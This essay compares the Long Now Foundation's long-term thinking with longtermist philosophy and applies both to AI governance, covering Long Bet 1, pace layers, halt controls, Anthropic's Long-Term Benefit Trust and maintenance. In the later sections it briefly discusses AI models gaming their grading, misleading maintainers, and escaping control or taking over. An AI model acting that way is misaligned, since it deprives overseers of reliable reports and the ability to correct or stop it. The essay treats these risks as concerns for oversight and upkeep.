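There is no good evidence that Brand or the Foundation influenced the argument for longtermism. Its documented sources are philosophers. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), published twelve years before the Foundation existed, Derek Parfit argued that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations. Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) added estimates of how many future lives were at stake. It argued that every delay in settling space loses a huge number of possible lives, but that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Greaves and MacAskill name this paper and a 2013 work by Nick Beckstead as the precedents for their own argument, and do not mention Brand there.

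According to the Forum post, MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* refers to the Foundation and to the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) principle of considering the next seven generations. In the post's description, both are earlier examples of long-term thinking, and MacAskill does not present the Foundation as a source of his theory. His debt to Parfit is clearer. The first chapter begins with a child who may cut herself on broken glass long after someone dropped it, and MacAskill writes in the book's *End Notes* that he modified the example from *Reasons and Persons*. The bibliography for the online-only notes has no entry for Brand or the Foundation. Five Books' *Books by Toby Ord* lists MacAskill's choice of the five best books on longtermism, which includes Ord's book but not Brand's.

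Critics who would benefit from showing a connection do not show one either. The media scholar Kemper (2024) opens *Deep Time and Microtime* with the Clock and treats it as an example of longtermist talk, but he traces the origins of longtermism to Bostrom, then Ord and MacAskill. Bostrom, Beckstead or Ord may have cited Brand in a footnote somewhere, but the argument does not depend on him, so a footnote would not make him a source of it.

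Brand drew on different books from Parfit and Bostrom. The Long Now Foundation's reading list, taken mostly from the bibliography of his *The Clock of the Long Now*, includes histories of the Library of Alexandria and of the Irish monks who preserved ancient texts, and a guide to using history in government. These books are about how things survive or get lost, whereas Parfit and Bostrom were asking how much it matters whether future people exist.

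Shared people and money make a slightly better case. *Long Now Foundation*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists none of the Oxford philosophers among the board members as of February 2026 or the emeritus members. The donors were similar, but the best-known gifts came from different people. Bezos paid for the Clock, while Elon Musk gave $1.5 million to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, according to Muñoz-Sueiro's *Longtermism*. Kemper names Bezos, Musk, Peter Thiel and Sam Bankman-Fried as funders of "one or more" organizations concerned with the deep future, but this does not show that any of them funded both the Long Now Foundation and longtermist organizations.

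People have since mixed the Long Now and longtermism together. Muñoz-Sueiro first heard of longtermism from a member of the Long Now Foundation, at a gathering of basket weavers in central Spain. The member presented the Clock, the Future Library and a plan to bring back the woolly mammoth as longtermist projects, and said he had already bought a ticket for a party in 2269. His talk is evidence that the philosophers' term reached the Clock's supporters, but it doesn't help establish whether the Clock's ideas reached the philosophers.

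The Long Now Foundation and longtermists still resemble each other in some ways. Both groups think people pay too little attention to the distant future. But the long now puts us in the middle of the story, whereas Greaves and MacAskill say that if humanity's history were a novel, we would be on "the very first page". The longest period Brand asks people to imagine, the next 10,000 years, is also short by longtermist standards. At ten billion lives per century, it would hold 10¹² people, which is 1% of Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the future population. It is fair to call the Foundation a precursor if that means only that it promoted long-term thinking earlier.

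### What each view tells people to do

The Foundation mostly tries to change habits of mind. In a passage quoted by Muñoz-Sueiro, Brand asks how to make long-term thinking "automatic and common instead of difficult and rare". The Foundation keeps an archive of languages for later generations without deciding in advance what they should use it for. Supporters can follow this approach without estimating probabilities.

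Longtermists rank actions by their expected effects. In *The moral case for long-term thinking*, MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) recommend reducing the risk of extinction, preventing climate change, guiding the development of AI and investing money for later use. Greaves and MacAskill discuss Adam, an imaginary graduate who could become either a development economist or an AI safety researcher, and conclude that AI safety is the better choice in expectation. The long now gives Adam a reason to think about this choice for longer, but it doesn't include a method for making it.

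A longtermist would have to judge the Clock by the same standard. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $42 million on AI safety would lower existential risk by about one part in 2.4 million. To be an equally good use of the money, the Clock would have to achieve as much by changing how its visitors think. It might, but nobody has measured its effect on them. A defender of the Clock could answer that the comparison works only if people already know which risks matter most, and the medieval longtermists are a good reason to doubt that.

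The two approaches have more in common when longtermists think about institutions. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, explore "institutional longtermism", the view that people should give significant weight to very long-term effects when they evaluate institutions. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, look beyond a small set of risks to options such as improving moral values and saving money for later generations to spend. A famous precedent for the second option is Benjamin Franklin's 1790 bequest of £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to pay out partly after 100 years and fully after 200. By 1990 the two funds had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million. The Forum post's objection is that such funds cannot grow forever, because within 500 years they would own between 40% and all of society's wealth. Like the Clock, they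 would also need trustworthy caretakers for centuries.

The post also complains more broadly that longtermists have yet to produce a promising new intervention that people would not already want for the sake of the present. AI safety is an example. If we count only the eight billion people alive now and suppose that a catastrophe would kill them all, Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures imply that $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.008 lives, a third as many as the same sum spent on bednets. But if the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the median answer in a survey of AI researchers that they cite, the same $100 saves 0.4 lives, 16 times as many as bednets. People who accept the higher figure can justify the work without appealing to the far future, though that appeal matters more to those who think the danger is small.

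### Kemper's criticism

Kemper thinks talk of the far future does harm now. He is interested in two timescales that people cannot perceive, the deep time of geology and the microtime in which digital systems act. He argues that the technology industry uses up deep time to produce microtime. Its devices need metals that took billions of years to form. Builders drilled through the Allegheny Mountains for a cable that saved share traders 1.3 milliseconds between Chicago and New York. Companies then use fast algorithms to hold people's attention and keep them consuming, which creates demand for more devices and mining.

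He argues that longtermism makes this acceptable. If the future could hold almost unlimited value, technological growth looks like a duty and dealing with present injustice looks like a distraction. By funding longtermists, Silicon Valley helps shape how people understand deep time, and the Clock makes the industry look as if it cares about the future while it acts carelessly in the present. In 2024 Michelle Bastian, who had earlier contrasted the Clock with Amazon's hurried schedules, made a similar criticism when she called it "chronowashing", by analogy with the greenwashing of polluting companies. The 2026 blog post *What We Owe the Future*, which shares its title with MacAskill's book, warns more generally that talk of future generations can become "cover for deferring justice" to poor communities that already suffer from mining and pollution.

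Longtermists have good replies to parts of this. Kemper says they want to maximize value without defining it, but Greaves and MacAskill define it as total welfare and then test other definitions. Greaves and MacAskill also look for far-future benefits that people can get without net harm in the near future, so their argument doesn't justify a mining company hurting anyone. In his notes, MacAskill criticizes climate policy as too shortsighted, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for hundreds of thousands of years. He also says in them that he is not defending the view that duties to future people override every other reason for action.

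But part of the criticism applies to the ideas themselves, whoever funds them. A strong longtermist will give low priority to any present suffering that has no lasting effects. Greaves and MacAskill say that their claim is only comparative and that near-term benefits can still be large, but this will not reassure people whose needs keep coming second. Muñoz-Sueiro reports that Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI. A donor who ranks causes by such numbers will send most of the money to AI.

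The claim about legitimation is mainly about the funders, and Kemper supports it less well. He shows that rich people gave money to longtermist organizations, but not that the gifts changed what companies did or what the public was willing to accept. He also extends his criticism of longtermism to the Clock too quickly. Brand's case for the Clock does not rank future people above present ones, so the objection to ranking does not apply to it. The remaining objection is to Bezos, and it would be much weaker if Amazon treated its workers better, even if the Clock stayed the same.

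## Long-term responsibility applied to AI

### The singularity at the Long Now

Brand and Hillis knew early on that AI could make their project look pointless. *The Singularity*, a chapter of Brand's 1999 book about the Clock, describes a point at which technology changes so fast that nobody can foresee what comes after it. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had borrowed the name from black hole physics. He expected machine intelligence to surpass people and then direct its own progress. Brand reports that Hillis used Vinge's term, and a version of Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) appeared in *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine that grew out of Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog*.

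Brand was more interested in how the prospect of the singularity affects people than in whether it would happen. He observed that people had begun to talk about the near future in months and the distant future in years, and that haste "switches from a vice to a virtue". He also feared that society would split, because only people near the leading edge of technology would still understand the world. He assumed that humanity would "somehow dodge it or finesse it", and recommended early warnings and "correctives", which he did not specify. Brand returned to the subject in 2004, when he wrote that acceleration makes long-term thinking seem "either impossible or irrelevant".

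In February 2007 Vinge gave a talk in the Foundation's series on long-term thinking. His published notes, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), define the singularity as the creation of beings who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative way. He still thought this was the most likely future apart from a catastrophe, and he admitted that it made long-term thinking impractical almost by definition. But planning beyond the next fifty years could matter a great deal if the singularity never came, so he devoted the talk to that case. He imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody gets the software to work, huge projects collapse and demand for better hardware disappears. After that, humanity might destroy itself in a nuclear war or settle into a long golden age. He found it more plausible that civilization would fall and recover repeatedly. Nobody knows how quickly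 it would recover, because we have only one history to study. He wanted self-sufficient settlements in space partly so that people could compare many histories.

In November 2026, jefftk's *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* cited an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that an "intelligence explosion" would start in 2027.

Vinge's two cases leave out the decisions people make before a singularity. Nobody can plan the year 3000 if machines beyond human understanding are going to run it, but people can influence which machines they build and who controls them. Brand asked Vinge how long AIs would be smart enough to exterminate humanity but not yet wise enough to keep it around. Vinge answered "about four hours", according to the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does Not Happen* (2007). If he was even roughly right, people would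 have to do all the useful work before AIs reached that stage.

### Long Bet 1

Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's register of wagers, keeps predictions public, along with the names of the people who made them. Its first bet is about AI. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, a member of the Foundation's first board, predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. In this test, judges exchange text messages with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

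The rules, which Kurzweil drew up with Kapor's advice and published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), make the test unusually demanding:

1. Three judges each interview one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate. This adds up to 24 hours of interviews in a trial, and each session has at least three trials.

2. The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.

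3. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three people.

The computer must meet both conditions, but the rules do not specify in how many of the trials. A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third member they choose together will have to decide that. If either man is unavailable, the Foundation must appoint someone to represent his views as he set them out in 2002, so the bet can continue after both men die.

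Nobody appears to have held a session under these rules, so the bet is still open and runs to the end of 2029. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed the test in 2014, Kurzweil said that it had not won him the bet, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014).

Later evidence is better, but it comes from shorter tests. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports an experiment in which judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but only 36% of the time when it had no instructions to play a particular character. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, found that only one participant mistook the older GPT-4 for a person, and suggested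 that short time limits explain the better results elsewhere. Their finding is relevant to a bet with two-hour interviews, but GPT-4 came out in 2023 and models have improved a great deal since. Kurzweil seems more likely to win. Forecasters answering Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) on the prediction site Metaculus have put his chances as high as 85%.

If Kurzweil wins, it will be for a different reason than the one he gave. He expected engineers to copy the workings of the brain, with the help of scanners the size of blood cells. In *Bet 1*, Kapor replied that a machine could not learn to pass for human by reading, because most knowledge of human experience is "never written down". Language models learned mainly from text, without a map of the brain, and can already pass short tests. The UC San Diego researchers think the models succeeded by making mistakes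 as a person would, which falls short of the full human intelligence that Kurzweil thought the test required.

Researchers largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) from CHIA, a Cambridge University center for AI research. The bet may therefore end up like the Swedish navy's oaks, which were ready on time but no longer needed. It still preserves two detailed arguments that anyone can now check. In 2022 Kevin Kelly offered to host another AI bet alongside it, a $500,000 challenge to Elon Musk, but Musk had not replied when Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) described the offer.

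### Pace layers when everything speeds up

Brand's pace layers, the six parts of a civilization that change at different speeds, have become a popular way to describe AI's effect on society. In July 2026 the writer Drew Breunig, in *When a sector goes too fast, it loses support*, sorted the AI industry into fourteen layers. Prompts change within days, while energy production and the stock of human-written text change over decades. He argues that investors are forcing the lower layers to move too fast. Data centers used to take decades from proposal to completion and now take years, so they are outrunning the organizations, governments and universities in the layers above. He links much of the public anger about AI to this mismatch. He also notes that visitors to an AI engineering fair leave thinking everyone is automating whole companies, while outsiders wonder why anyone needs the data centers.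 Brand feared a similar split in 1999.

But Breunig has changed the order of the layers. Brand puts infrastructure above governance, so data centers should normally change faster than laws. Breunig puts data centers below governance, which makes their faster change look like a fault in the system. The model has no rule for deciding which order is right, so a writer can make normal friction look like a crisis by moving a layer.

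The pseudonymous writer deepfates goes further in *Attention is All You Need*, published in the Foundation's own journal in October 2026, arguing that AI "accelerates all the pace layers at once". Earlier technologies spread through society gradually, but AI systems can communicate and coordinate as people do, and society depends on these activities.

If deepfates is right in the strictest sense, and every layer speeds up by the same factor, Brand's model gives little cause for alarm. Suppose businesses adapt in a month and laws take ten years. If both become ten times faster, laws are still 120 times slower than businesses. Uneven acceleration causes trouble because it can widen this gap. If businesses become 100 times faster and lawmaking only twice as fast, laws become 6,000 times slower than businesses.

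Uneven acceleration is much more likely, because some processes cannot be sped up. Children still take about twenty years to grow up, so nobody can find out in two years how a childhood spent with AI companions turns out. The slow layers are useful because they keep only what has survived long trials like this. Speeding up government could therefore do harm too. Brand blamed sudden changes of governance for the catastrophes of the French and Russian revolutions. In his model, a government that stays slow may fail to restrain AI, and one that moves very fast may lose what earlier generations learned.

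Technical controls on AI can act much faster than legislation. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act, one of three major proposals in the US Congress, would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

The comparison favors OpenAI, though, because the 35 seconds measure how fast the company can use a control it has already built, whereas the 18 months are for building one. The 35 seconds also start only when someone gives the order, and the hard part may be noticing the danger and agreeing to stop. A regulator with the right powers could also send an order in minutes. Governments therefore do not have to legislate at the speed of AI if they decide in advance who has the authority to stop a model and what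 evidence is enough, and leave the switch to people who can use it quickly. The draft act moves in this direction, since it would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but it is not yet law.

### If there are only three years

Many people who work on AI would say that all this is too slow. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. On that timeline, a law passed today with an 18-month delay would take effect halfway through the period of danger.

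Long projects still have value despite this objection. If the chance of a catastrophe before 2030 were 50%, a library for readers in 2114 would keep half its expected value. The objection works better as an argument about priorities. Someone planning a cathedral loses little by starting three years later, but work to prevent a takeover in 2028 has to happen before then. People who accept Christiano's warning therefore have good reason to do the urgent work first.

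In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they argue that its effects will come more slowly, at the pace of human and organizational change. They therefore recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient. In Brand's terms, they expect the slow layers to keep constraining the fast ones. Kelly is also skeptical of dramatic endings, and in an interview with Gilman (2026), *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, he refuses to believe in either heaven or hell.

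The central question is whether people must adopt AI before it can do great damage. A hospital has to buy software, train its staff and change its routines before AI can transform medicine, and Kapoor and his colleagues are right that this takes time. But an AI that escaped its developers' control would not depend on such adoption. Slow adoption protects society much less in this case, which is the one that worries Christiano, so the argument Kapoor and his colleagues make does not fully answer his.

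### Lock-in and the long reflection

Short timelines can also make the distant future more relevant, because a decision made in weeks may have effects that last for centuries. This could happen through lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or power arrangements become very hard to change for a very long time. For example, a government that replaced its soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems would no longer depend on people who could refuse its orders.

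William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. They ask readers to imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into a decade. At that rate, about eight months would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test. Governments would face a series of similarly rushed decisions about new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorships, resources in space and the moral status of digital beings. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should prepare now rather than leave all of these decisions to smarter AI advisers, because some will have to be made before those advisers exist.

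In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from existential risk and then enter a "long reflection", a period for working out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible. The proposal calls for the same patience as the long now, although nothing shows that Ord took it from Brand.

Someone would have to stop impatient countries and companies from acting during the reflection, and an authority strong enough to do this everywhere might never give up its power, which would also be lock-in. A modest version is easier to defend. Lawmakers can put expiry dates on emergency powers, and companies can avoid giving an AI system authority that nobody can take back. People would have to ask whether those living in 2050 could undo what we decide now, but they wouldn't have to agree on the ideal future. The answer will sometimes be a guess, since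 nobody has seen an AI lock-in and learned to recognize its early stages.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust meant to protect long-term interests from short-term pressure. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the plan. The Trust is a "purpose trust", which under Delaware law serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Its aim is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic planned for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They would serve one-year terms, choose their own successors and gradually gain the power to elect most of the board. Christiano was one of the first trustees.

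The company's filing to go public in October 2026 shows how power is now divided, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). The Trust elects a majority of the board, a power with no end date, and trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share owned by their holding company, so public shareholders have almost no control. The founders can give away most of their wealth without losing that vote, but their control ends if the holding company has fewer than three of them for 90 days.

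This gives the Trust an advantage as a steward, since it can pass its power on after the founders have gone. The Trust can also be changed. Under the 2023 plan, most amendments would need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the stockholders. As a safeguard, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. If that rule survives the move to the stock market and the founders' share counts towards it, nobody can assemble a supermajority without the founders. The founders would then be the Trust's main protection, and the Trust would become more vulnerable when their control ends. But removing the safeguard could lock in a badly designed Trust.

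Investors could defeat the Trust's purpose without amending anything. The trustees choose directors but do not run the company, so they may learn about a dangerous project too late to stop it. Because they pick their own successors, a few poor choices could weaken the Trust for years. Directors may sincerely decide that slowing down would only help a less careful rival. Formal power can also fail under pressure. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's trustees have not yet faced a public test of this kind.

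No source ties the Trust to the Long Now, and Anthropic's 2023 description of the Trust does not mention the Foundation or its Clock. The Trust resembles the caretaker that Carlston thought would be harder to design than the Clock, but the resemblance is not evidence of influence.

### Stewardship as upkeep

Stewart Brand's recent work is about looking after things that already exist. His website describes *Maintenance: Of Everything, Part One* (2026), the first of two planned volumes, as an argument that taking responsibility for such things is "a radical act". He thinks maintenance keeps civilization going but people put it off because it is tedious. His subjects include corrosion, repair manuals and how armies keep their equipment working. The website's description of the book does not mention AI, but deepfates links the two by presenting the essay on AI as a report about "the maintenance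 of civilization".

Upkeep is a better model for AI stewardship than cathedral building, because the work has no completion date. Companies change their models every few months, and each change can make a safety test unreliable. Someone has to keep the monitoring running, repair security holes and make sure the people who can halt a model still know how. This work doesn't depend on a forecast about the year 12000, and it is worth doing whether Christiano or Kapoor is right about the next three years.

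Brand opens the book with the 1968 Golden Globe race, in which nine men set out to sail around the world alone without stopping. Robin Knox-Johnston kept repairing a small, leaking boat and was the only one to finish. Donald Crowhurst left in a boat that was not ready, radioed false positions that led people following his reports to believe he was doing well, and never came home. If an AI system learned to game its grading, its maintainers would be misled in a similar way, so they cannot rely on its scores and need ways to inspect the system itself.
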